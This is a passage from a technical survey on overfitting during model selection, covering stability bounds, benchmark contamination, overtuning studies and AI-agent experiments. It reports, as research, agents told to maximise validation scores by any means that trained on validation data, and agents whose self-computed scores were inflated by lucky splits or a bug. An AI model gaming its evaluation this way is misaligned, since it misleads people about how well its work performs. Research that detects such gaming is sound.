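where S ∪ {v′} is the training set with v′ added. Adding one validation example to the training set then lowers the expected validation loss by at most β_V. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that if β_V is smaller than the smallest difference between any two candidates' validation losses, the ranking of the candidates survives on average.

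Their theorem derives validation stability from on-average replace-one stability. It assumes that the learner minimises training error, has replace-one stability β(n), and has an expected training error that falls by at most ε(n) when the training set gains a fresh example. The learner is then validation-stable with rate (3 + 1/m)β(n) + ε(n).

The replacement identity gives a shorter proof. Let Rₙ be the expected risk and Tₙ the expected training error after training on n examples.

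1. With probability 1 − 1/m, v and v′ are different. Neither predictor has trained on v, so its expected loss goes from Rₙ to Rₙ₊₁.
2. With probability 1/m, v and v′ are the same example. It has now become a training example, so its expected loss goes from Rₙ to Tₙ₊₁.
3. The average fall in loss is therefore (Rₙ − Rₙ₊₁) + (Rₙ₊₁ − Tₙ₊₁)/m.
4. The risk is the training error plus the gap, and the expected gap is at most β in size. So Rₙ − Rₙ₊₁ is at most ε + 2β, and the last part is at most β/m. The total is at most (2 + 1/m)β + ε, slightly better than the published bound.

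This proof does not assume that the learner minimises training error, so it applies to k-NN, which doesn't minimise it. It also separates the real benefit of one more training example, Rₙ − Rₙ₊₁, from the bias, which is the gap divided by m. With 10,000 validation examples and the 0–1 loss, this bias cannot exceed 0.0001 for any learner, even one that memorises every training example.

The theorem therefore covers the case in which stability matters least. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that it applies when p is about 1/m, or one added example on average, but their experiments use values of p up to 0.5 and higher. Even with one added example, the theorem does not guarantee a correct choice for the single-nearest-neighbour rule. That rule's replace-one stability equals its risk, which is about 0.03 on the handwritten digits they used. The theorem's limit is then about 0.09, far larger than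 the accuracy difference of around 0.002 between neighbouring values of k.

The theorem also does not establish that the validation loss rarely changes much on a single data set, which is its intended use. It bounds the average change in loss, in which increases and decreases can cancel. The paper's appendix reaches that conclusion by applying Markov's inequality to the absolute change, which the theorem does not bound.

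### What the experiments found

For the learners with known stability results, Tennenholtz and colleagues used presampling on MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained on 50,000 images and validated on 10,000. For the neural network, a DenseNet, they used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A DenseNet has shortcut connections that pass the output of each layer directly to later layers.

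| Learner and data | What they chose | Choice as p rose | Rise in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, MNIST | k, from 1 to 7 | k = 1 throughout | 0.7% |
| k-NN, MNIST with shifted validation and test data | k | k = 3 throughout | 0.9% |
| SVM, MNIST | kernel width | unchanged | under 0.1% |
| SVM, MNIST with half the training data | kernel width | unchanged | 2.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | learning rate, nine values | wrong above p = 0.075 | 93.1% to 94.2% at p = 0.05 |
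| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | batch size, four values | wrong above p = 0.1 | 93.3% to 94.1% at p = 0.05 |

They also fitted polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 to noisy points from a cubic curve, with ten points for training and five for validation. The choice of degree stayed correct even at p = 1, when all five validation points were in the training set.

The SVM gained little from extra data when the training set was large, which Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute to the SVM's small number of support vectors. Adding an example that does not become a support vector leaves the SVM unchanged, so the score on that example is the same whether or not the SVM has trained on it.

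DenseNet's validation accuracy rose steeply with p. At p = 0.025, the chosen learning rate was 2.3 times the standard value. Its validation accuracy of 96% was 2.5 points above its test accuracy of 93.5%, but it was still the right choice because its test accuracy was the highest of the nine learning rates tested. At p = 0.1, the user would have chosen 1.2 times the standard value, which reached 99% on the validation set, but 2.3 times the standard value was still the best on the test set, at 94%. The error was a single step on the grid of nine evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 8.9 times the standard value.

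A user cannot consult the test set to decide how large p may be. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore suggest plotting validation accuracy against p and choosing p at the "knee", where the curve begins to flatten. They reason that by then the network has gained most of the benefit of the extra data but has not yet begun to overfit the validation examples. In all their experiments, the choices to the left of the knee were correct. The rule has no theoretical guarantee, and it takes a lot of computation because every point on the curve requires training all the candidates again.

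### When does the ranking survive?

The proof above extends to any number of presampled examples. Once a validation example has joined the training set, its expected loss is the expected training error. The other validation examples are still fresh, so their expected loss is the risk. If a share p of the validation set has joined, then

expected validation loss = (1 − p) × risk + p × training error = risk − p × gap

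where all these quantities refer to the enlarged training set. Each candidate's score is therefore too good by p times its generalisation gap. If all candidates have the same gap, their ranking does not change. A worse candidate overtakes a better one when p times the difference between their gaps exceeds the difference between their risks.

Stability helps keep the ranking intact because a stable learner has a small gap under every setting. The ranking is also preserved in expectation if every candidate interpolates, so that all training errors are zero. Each expected validation loss is then 1 − p times the risk, so for any p below 1 the expected losses have the same order as the risks. Mixing the data favours none of these candidates, even though they are as unstable at their training points as their risks allow. The worst case is a mixture of candidates that memorise and candidates that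 do not.

Choosing k is such a case, because k = 1 gives zero training error and a larger k usually does not. Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) report test errors on MNIST of 3.09% for k = 1 and 2.95% for k = 3, the lowest error among the five values of k tried. Suppose the true accuracies are 96.9% for k = 1 and 97.1% for k = 3, the three-neighbour rule gets 99% of stored examples right, and the extra data do not change these figures.

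| p | Validation accuracy, k = 1 | Validation accuracy, k = 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.90% | 97.10% | k = 3 |
| 0.1 | 97.21% | 97.29% | k = 3 |
| 0.2 | 97.52% | 97.48% | k = 1 |
| 0.5 | 98.45% | 98.05% | k = 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | k = 1 |

The choice changes at p = 0.002/0.012, or about 0.17. Both accuracies rise in a straight line, so the user gets no warning from a bend in the plot.

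In the 2018 experiment, k = 1 was the best choice even without validation data in training. Memorisation could only favour it further, so the experiment could not have revealed this kind of overfitting. The polynomial experiment has a similar weakness. The points came from a cubic, so degree 3 was presumably the right answer. It is also the most flexible candidate, so it fits its training points at least as well as the others do.

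The run with shifted data is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Tennenholtz and colleagues flipped images at random in the validation and test sets and made the digit 9 more common there. k = 3 remained the best choice as p rose, even though memorisation favours k = 1. By the formula, this requires k = 3 to have a large lead in true accuracy. For example, if k = 1 has a true accuracy of 90% and k = 3 gets 96% of stored examples right, k = 3 needs a true accuracy above 94% to win at p = 0.5. On ordinary MNIST its lead is about 0.1 points. k = 3 could also have won for another reason if the experiment drew new flips each time it used an image. A stored image would then often differ from the version used for scoring, and k = 1 would lose much of its advantage. The paper's phrase "random flipping" could describe either new flips or fixed ones.

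### Was stability the cause?

Tennenholtz and colleagues "suspect" that strong stability in practice explains why the SVM and k-NN did not overfit in model selection. They did not measure any learner's stability, and DenseNet differed from the other learners in several other ways. It was trained on a different data set, and its candidate models differed in learning rate or batch size, which affect how training proceeds. Its published plots also come from batch sampling, while those for the other learners come from presampling.

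The difference in procedure also affects how validation accuracy changes with p. Tennenholtz and colleagues observed that accuracy rose linearly with p for the stable learners but flattened out for DenseNet. Under presampling, the formula predicts a straight line for any learner whose risk and gap stay roughly constant, even an unstable one. Under batch sampling, a larger p means that the network trains on every validation image more often, and accuracy must level off as it approaches 100%. However, the paper reports similar results for DenseNet with presampling, so the procedure may not account for the whole contrast in results.

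A plausible reason for DenseNet's wrong choices is that the network memorises the validation images more under some settings than others, even with the same exposure. At p = 0.1, it trains on each validation image about 80 times and each training image about 270 times, so it probably doesn't fit the validation images fully. How closely it fits them may depend on the learning rate or batch size.

Chance is another possible reason. The split leaves only 5,000 test images, so an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of 0.34 points, and the learning rate that scores best on the test set may not be the best one. The same noise affects the rise from 93.1% to 94.2%, or 55 images, but the gain is still sizeable, at about 2.3 standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent and more if they overlap.

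No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. A later method with the same name, *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), addresses a different problem. It fine-tunes a model on validation data to identify which training examples are worth using.

### Evidence from leaked test examples

Related evidence comes from research on contamination, in which test examples accidentally end up in the training data. The test set is then like a validation set that was partly used for training.

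Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 have near-duplicates, most of them in the training set. They replaced these test images with new ones and tested six network architectures on both versions. On CIFAR-100, the error rates rose by 12% to 14% of their original values, and the ranking did not change. In the interpolating case above, where every network labels its duplicates perfectly, removing a 10% overlap should raise every error rate by a similar amount, 0.1/0.9 or 11%.

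On CIFAR-10, the rise was 8% to 12%, about three times what the same calculation predicts, so the replacement images may have been harder than average. Two architectures, one of them a DenseNet, swapped ranks, but their original error rates were 3.89% and 3.90%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Deep networks can therefore keep their ranking when the test set is contaminated, provided they all memorise about equally.

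Contamination affects large language models in a similar way. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares models' accuracy on published benchmark questions with their accuracy on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The rankings of 47 public models on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed much only when some models gained about 16 percentage points more than others.

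However, public models vary widely in ability, whereas the candidates in a hyperparameter search may differ by a fraction of a point, so a much smaller difference in how much they gain from leaked examples could change which one is chosen. Xiao and Cheng also analysed models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. Compared with clean models, the average advantage on the original wording was 11 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 23 points at 0.0001, although it varied widely between models. On one mathematics benchmark, the model trained at the higher learning rate fell 17 places when the questions were paraphrased, while the model trained at the lower rate rose one place. Candidates that differ only in learning rate can therefore gain unequally from the same leaked examples, as DenseNet's candidates may have done.

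The effect of contamination also depends on model size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on language models with 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. For any given number of copies, the larger models benefited more. Choosing a model's size with a contaminated validation set would therefore tend to favour larger models.

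The timing of exposure also matters. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), the effect of even 12 repetitions of a test question became insignificant after enough further training on other data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed that the effect grows with repetition and can fade, but still detected the effect of 144 repetitions after a long period of further training. In the 2018 procedure, validation batches can occur up to the end of training, which leaves little time for forgetting. Using them only early in training might bias the scores less.

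Contamination can inflate test scores even for methods with stability guarantees. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted age, attention problems and reasoning scores from brain scans. They repeated some participants in the data, so that the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. With 20% of participants repeated, the correlation between predicted and true values rose by 0.06 to 0.45 for SVM regression, by 0.04 to 0.29 for ridge regression, and by at most 0.17 for connectome-based predictive modelling.

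The stability bounds for SVM regression and ridge regression guarantee little if λ is small. The main data set had at most about 600 participants, and each model used about 1,800 features, enough for a weakly regularised linear model to fit its training data almost exactly. The inflation was greatest for outcomes the models could barely predict. For attention problems, ridge regression's correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.29. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not test whether inflated scores led to the wrong model being chosen, but the inflation differed between the three methods and would favour SVM regression in a comparison. They also suggest that neural networks would be more susceptible because they can memorise data, though they did not test any.

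### Using all the data without the bias

With presampling, a user can avoid the bias by scoring candidates only on the validation examples that were not added to the training set. These examples are known and were selected at random, so the score is a fair estimate of the risk. At p = 0.17, this reduces 10,000 validation examples to 8,300 and increases the standard error by about 10%. The difference between a candidate's scores on the added and remaining examples also estimates its gap. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, inserting test examples into the training data at known rates to correct the scores. Batch sampling rules out scoring on unseen validation examples because it leaves almost none.

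A more common solution is to use a clean validation set to choose a model, then retrain that model on all the data. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this "Train after Test" and object that it makes performance estimates too optimistic. But retraining cannot affect a choice that has already been made, and the chosen model's validation score is optimistic with or without retraining. They did not compare the two approaches experimentally. Their baseline DenseNet trained on 40,000 images. Retraining would have used 55,000, which might have produced some or all of the 1.1-point gain. It would also have meant training only one more network, while the knee plot requires nine more for each value of p.

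Retraining does not always help, because the best settings for 40,000 examples may not be the best for 55,000. *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation* (Ram, Gray and colleagues, 2023) analyses when retraining helps and proposes a rule for deciding whether to do it. On synthetic data, the rule did at least as well as always retraining or never retraining. Some studies retrain as standard. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compares three ways of validating image classifiers, all of which end by retraining the winning configuration once on the combined training and validation data.

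Retraining also leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop, so the user must take the number of training steps from the earlier runs. Partly for this reason, *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, keeps all the models from cross-validation and averages their predictions. Every example is then used for training, but each model is still scored on examples it wasn't trained on. Averaging five of these models was more accurate than retraining a single one for RealMLP, a neural network, but not consistently for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Retraining five models and averaging them was usually even more accurate.

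## Which learners overfit selection in large studies, and what happens when the search is long?

Cawley and Talbot's examples of harmful tuning come from one kernel method on small data sets, so they do not show how common the problem is or which learners it affects most. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer studied both questions in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* by reanalysing seven published collections of tuning runs. Together, the collections cover neural networks, decision trees and combinations of trees, linear models, k-NN and SVMs, and each includes validation and test results. The main analysis covers random searches, in which earlier scores do not affect which configuration is tried next.

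### How often tuning goes wrong

As a search proceeds, Schneider and colleagues record each configuration that is the best so far on validation data. They measure overtuning as the difference between the final choice's test error and the lowest test error among these configurations. To compare tasks, they divide this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any of these configurations achieved over the first one.

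Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later best-so-far configuration reaches 15%, and the search ends with one at 16%. The search has lost one of the five percentage points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. If it ended at 21%, the value would be 1.2, and the user would have done better to keep the first configuration. Values above 1 count as severe overtuning.

Overtuning was absent in about 60% of runs, below 0.1 in 70%, and severe in 10%, meaning that the run ended worse than it began. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which test performance improved by less than 0.001, because the overtuning ratio is then unstable or undefined. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the share among all runs could be above or below 10%. Results varied widely between collections. One set of networks for regression had almost no overtuning,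 while in two other collections more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

A search with overtuning can still be worthwhile. In an example from the paper, one user tries a single configuration, which has a test error of 35%. Another user tries ten and ends with one at 22%, after passing over one at 20%. Only the second user has overtuned, but that user has the better model.

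### Boosted trees, networks and linear models

A collection of tuning runs by Nagler and colleagues (2024) allows a controlled comparison of four learners: the elastic net, XGBoost, CatBoost and a neural network. The elastic net is a linear model that penalises both the absolute values and the squares of its weights. XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tuned every learner on ten classification tasks with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, using three performance measures and four ways of splitting the data. With ten repetitions, this makes 14,400 runs of 500 random configurations each.

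Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to these runs. The last two columns of the table apply their estimates to the hardest case, in which the user has 500 examples, holds out 100 for validation and selects by accuracy.

| Learner | Odds of overtuning, relative to the elastic net | Chance of overtuning after 500 configurations | Test accuracy lost, compared with the best of the 500 |
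|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 1 | 34% | 1.1 points |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 64% | 2.3 points |
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 67% | 1.5 points |
| CatBoost | 5.0 | 72% | 1.8 points |

The choice of learner mattered more than the amount of data. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples cut the odds of overtuning by 47%, and replacing the single split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by 38%. With both changes, the estimated chance of overtuning falls to 15% for the elastic net and 46% for CatBoost, if the changes help every learner equally, as the statistical model assumes. The odds roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations searched and then levelled off.

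CatBoost overtuned most often, but the network lost the most accuracy. In runs with any overtuning, relative overtuning was typically 15 times as large for CatBoost as for the elastic net, 9 times as large for XGBoost and 3 times as large for the network. The values for boosted trees may be high partly because these models often work well without tuning. If tuning can gain only half a point, losing that half point gives a relative overtuning of 1.

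The order of the learners differs in other collections. In two of them, boosted trees were relatively robust and neural networks were more prone to overtuning. In a third, TabRepo, CatBoost and two kinds of neural network were more prone to it than the other learners, including k-NN, random forests, linear models and XGBoost. This is the paper's only comment on k-NN. Another collection includes SVMs, but the paper shows their results only as curves and does not discuss them.

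### Signs of the problem in SVMs

Lévesque (2018) studied SVMs more directly, tuning them on 118 data sets. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque saw validation performance improve while test performance got worse, and considered this a serious problem on small data sets. Lévesque did not measure how often this happened. The indirect evidence for it is that changes designed to prevent overfitting in model selection improved the test results.

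One such change was reshuffling, which scores each configuration on a new random split of the data. Under a fixed split, a configuration that happens to suit the validation examples keeps its advantage throughout the search. Reshuffling helped most when Lévesque used a single split instead of cross-validation. Setting aside more data for the final choice made results worse, because it left less for the search.

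Reshuffling can favour a candidate that gets an easier split, because candidates no longer share the same validation examples. In the runs by Nagler and colleagues, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% overall. But it lowered them by 23% for single splits scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

A tree method had the highest odds of overtuning in the controlled comparison, and SVMs can overtune too, so these findings do not fit a simple division between stable learners and neural networks. A stability explanation would predict the elastic net's low odds, because its squared penalty gives the objective curvature, and the proof for SVMs therefore also covers it when the penalty is fixed. However, the elastic net has only two main settings, and all its candidates are linear models, whose scores probably share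 most of their random error. The odds might therefore be low even if stability played no part. Schneider and colleagues did not measure stability, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

### When each score guides the next attempt

In a random search, the user could list all the candidates before seeing any score. In an adaptive search, the user chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, so these candidates depend on the validation examples even if none of them is trained on those examples.

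An extreme strategy shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and there are 5,000 validation examples. A user submits 500 random sets of predictions, and the best one scores about 52% by luck. The user then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all 500. Each score gives a little information about the validation labels, and the vote combines it, so the vote scores about 60% on the validation set although its true accuracy is still 50%.

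Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of the configurations already tried and uses it to pick a promising one to try next. Schneider and colleagues compared two programs of this kind, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search in searches of 250 configurations. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. Adaptive search did little harm here overall, since HEBO's final choices were slightly closer to the best configuration in the search than random search's were, and SMAC3's showed no significant difference.

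### Making the selection procedure stable

In theory, making the selection procedure stable can protect a validation set even from a hostile user. The procedure takes the m validation examples and returns a predictor, so it is a learner with those examples as its training set. By the replacement identity, the expected gap between the chosen predictor's risk and its validation error equals the average change in loss at a validation example when a fresh example replaces it in the validation set. This holds however many scores the user saw and whatever the user did with them.

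Replacing one validation example can change which of two close candidates is selected, even if both are stable SVMs. Adding random noise to the validation scores can make the choice stable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2016) develop this approach using differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if replacing one example never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. For a loss between 0 and 1, the replacement then changes the expected loss at any point by at most e^ε − 1. If ε is 0.02, the chosen predictor's validation error is on average at most about two percentage points below its true error. Anything a user computes from private scores is equally private, so the guarantee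 also covers searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates.

A simple method, which satisfies a slightly relaxed version of this condition, adds normally distributed noise to every score before the user sees it. Replacing one validation example moves a score by at most 1/m, which is hard to detect if the noise has a much larger standard deviation s. If the user sees k noisy scores and nothing else about the validation set, the expected gap is at most

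√k/(2ms)

With 50,000 validation examples, s = 0.01 and 100 scores, this is one percentage point. Ten times as many validation examples allow a hundred times as many scores under the same limit. But noise of one percentage point can hide the small differences a user is looking for.

Another approach is to tell the user less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, adapt an earlier method by Blum and Hardt so that the user learns only whether each new model beats the best one so far. Their guarantee comes from counting the possible answers:

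1. Fix the training data and the random seeds. What the user tries next then depends only on the earlier yes-or-no answers.
2. Each possible sequence of answers therefore leads to one fixed model, whatever the validation examples are.
3. Suppose the user makes at most 50 attempts. The first always counts as an improvement, so the seventh improvement can follow about 14 million different sequences.
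4. The probability that a fixed model's validation error is far from its risk falls exponentially with m. A modest margin can therefore cover all 14 million models at once.

With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence in all the improvements together, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. The seventh model's margin is only about twice the first's, although it allows for 14 million possible models instead of one.

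### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Most researchers use neither safeguard, and many have reused the same test sets for years. Even so, they have overfitted less than theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

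Bertran and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description has little room for details about individual validation examples. This is hard to test on human researchers because they cannot forget what they have seen, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier work.

In the experiment, one agent improved a model over up to several hundred attempts, seeing only the model's validation score after each. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third received this summary and the training data, but no validation data, and had to rebuild the model. All three were instances of the language model Claude Opus. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model.

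The first agent's models did about as well on a separate holdout set as on the validation set throughout the search. Most of them were neural networks, so a long search over networks does not necessarily overfit the validation set. But every validation set had at least 5,000 examples, compared with 100 in the hardest case of the tuning study. For a model with a 10% error rate, the standard error of the score is 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 examples and 3 percentage points with 100.

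Bertran and colleagues took summaries at 41 points where the first agent had reached a new best score, and the rebuilt model matched the original at 38 of them. When the third agent received no summary, it did only about as well as the first agent's earliest model, so the summaries carried useful information. The strategy for the language model differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Performance held when the summary was compressed to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, when the summary lost details such as the batch size.

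"Matched" is a loose standard that allows a relative shortfall of 5%, so a rebuilt model with 89.3% accuracy would match an original with 94%. The experiment shows that large gains survive compression, but good settings in a search often differ by less than a percentage point. The formal guarantee for short summaries is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 percentage points, and the guarantee covers only the rebuilt model.

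The one-bit method, in which agents learned only whether they had improved, gave stronger guarantees. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores. For the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the counting argument gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The agents then trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. In all 38 cases, summaries of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result,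 compared with 6 of the other 64.

Short summaries can therefore expose a model that has trained on validation data. This was a relatively easy test because the third agent had no validation examples to train on. The experiment provides little evidence about milder overfitting from using validation scores alone, because no clear case of it occurred.

### Overfitting or noise on MLE-bench?

Other research on AI agents seemed to show serious overfitting. MLE-bench measures how often an agent would have won a medal in 75 past Kaggle competitions. On a smaller version of it, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving how agents search for solutions. They also found that choosing each final submission by its test score, instead of its validation score, would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13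 points. This gap is at least as large as the gain from better search, though part of it is unavoidable because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

Several of the same researchers later offered a different explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), where they argue that the problem was inconsistent scoring. In the earlier set-up, agents chose their own validation splits and calculated their own scores. A mediocre solution could win because of a lucky split, and in one case a bug produced perfect validation scores.

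To test this, they fixed the splits at the start, hid the validation labels and had a separate program calculate every score. They used one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth only to make the final choice. They ran the agents on 30 competitions and recorded the percentile at which the submissions would have ranked among all entries.

| Scoring | Average percentile after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
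|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, test performance kept rising as the search ran longer, even when the final submission was chosen on the same data that guided the search. Choosing it on the untouched tenth instead made little difference, though it should have given clearly better results if the search had overfitted the data that guided it. After 72 hours, the submissions were less than four percentile points below those with the best test scores.

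This is good evidence that the agents did not gradually adapt to one validation set. But choosing a solution because of a lucky split is also overfitting in model selection. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use "overfitting" only for gradual adaptation, so the two explanations are more similar than they first appear.

The new protocol also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from consistent splits and how much from preventing bugs and inflated scores. Changing splits may not be the main problem, since reshuffling improved Lévesque's results for SVMs.

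Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power. So far, longer searches have continued to help. The agent in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions with its time limit raised to 48 hours, and the paper reports no sign of a plateau. The agent ran only once at each time limit, so some of the improvement may be chance.

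## Is a neural network trained by gradient descent stable?

The stability proof for SVMs relies on the curvature of the objective, and the one for k-NN relies on each example affecting only nearby predictions. Neither proof works for a neural network, because its loss can curve downwards as well as upwards and each example can affect every weight. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) instead analysed training step by step and proved that it is stable if it is short and its steps shrink quickly. But networks trained in the usual way can memorise random labels, so they cannot have a small stability rate that holds for every distribution.

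### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt and colleagues analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks one training example at a time and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest. The length of the move is the step size α, also called the learning rate, times the steepness of the loss. Two constants describe the loss as a function of the weights:

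- L limits its slope. If the weights move by a distance d, the loss on any example changes by at most Ld.
- B limits how quickly the slope changes. If the weights move by d, the gradient changes by at most Bd. A loss is smooth if it has a finite B. The hinge loss is not smooth, because its slope jumps at a corner.

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, L = 1 and B = 1/4.

Suppose we run SGD on S and on Sⁱ, with the same starting weights and the same random choice of positions. The distance δ between the two weight vectors is zero at the start. Suppose also that the loss is convex and no step size exceeds 2/B.

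1. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets share. If there is only one weight, this step multiplies the difference between the runs by 1 − α × curvature. The curvature lies between 0 and B, so the factor lies between −1 and 1, and the runs do not move apart. The same is true with many weights.
2. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αL, so δ grows by at most 2αL.
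3. On average, δ therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. After T steps, its expected value is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes.
4. The losses of the two runs differ by at most Lδ at any point, which gives

γ ≤ (2L²/n)(α₁ + … + α_T)

As before, γ is uniform stability measured by replacing an example. Because SGD makes random choices during training, the definition here averages over them.

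With L = 1, n = 50,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, ten passes through the data take 500,000 steps. The step sizes add up to 5,000, so γ and the expected generalisation gap are both at most 0.2. Each pass adds 2L²α to the limit regardless of n, so more data lower the limit only if the user also reduces the step size or the number of passes. One pass with α = 1/√n gives a limit of 2/√n, or about 0.009, the same rate as for an SVM with λ = 1/√n.

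Adding the SVM's penalty λ‖w‖² to a smooth convex loss makes the limit independent of training time. The penalty shrinks the distance between the two runs by a factor of 1 − 2αλ at every step, which offsets the occasional increases. The limit becomes L²/(λn), where L now includes the slope of the penalty. This is the SVM's rate, but the proof does not assume that training finds the exact minimum.

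### When the loss is not convex

In a neural network, the curvature can be as low as −B, so a step on a shared example can multiply δ by up to 1 + αB. For example, two runs on opposite sides of a ridge can descend into different valleys even if they use the same examples from then on. If αB = 0.01, δ can double every 70 steps, which allows more than 700 doublings in one pass through 50,000 examples.

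Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by requiring the step size at step t to be at most c/t, for some constant c. The growth factors then multiply to about T^(Bc), a power of T instead of an exponential. They also use the fact that SGD usually takes a while to reach the changed example. The probability of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the two runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are usually small. With the best choice of t₀, losses between 0 and 1, and q = Bc, the result is

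γ ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1))

For L = B = c = 1, n = 50,000 and ten passes, the limit is 0.04. If B is 10, the limit rises to 3.6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. For the limit to be small, T must stay well below n^(1+1/q). That allows many thousands of passes for q = 1, but only about three for q = 10. In a deep network, L and B can be very large because slopes multiply from layer to layer. A user can keep q small by reducing c, but this makes the steps even smaller.

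The steps are already very small for c = 1. Over ten passes they add up to 13.7, compared with 5,000 for a constant step size of 0.01, and the last nine passes together contribute less than the first ten steps. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, point out that steps this small do not guarantee a low training loss. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found that an 18-layer image network trained faster on CIFAR-10 and reached higher test accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

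The analysis does help explain some common training techniques. Gradient clipping caps the length of each gradient and therefore L. Dropout, which sets a random part of each update to zero in this analysis, shortens the average step. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, reduces B in the growth factor by the strength of the decay. Hardt and colleagues did not know whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, helps or harms stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) examines that question.

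The argument does not cover gradient descent on the whole training set. Each step uses every example, including the changed one, so the two runs can separate from the first step, while the steps are still large. If training starts on a ridge of the loss surface, a single example can determine which valley it ends in. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for this method on non-convex losses.

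Their experiments suggest that the bounds are pessimistic for SGD. They trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example, using a constant step size in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth.

### Networks can memorise random labels

A tighter proof for SGD could not give a small rate for every distribution. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, 2016) shows this with an experiment. The team trained standard networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with labels drawn at random from the ten classes, keeping the network, step sizes and all other settings the same. The table gives the results without weight decay or randomly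 cropped images.

| Network | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
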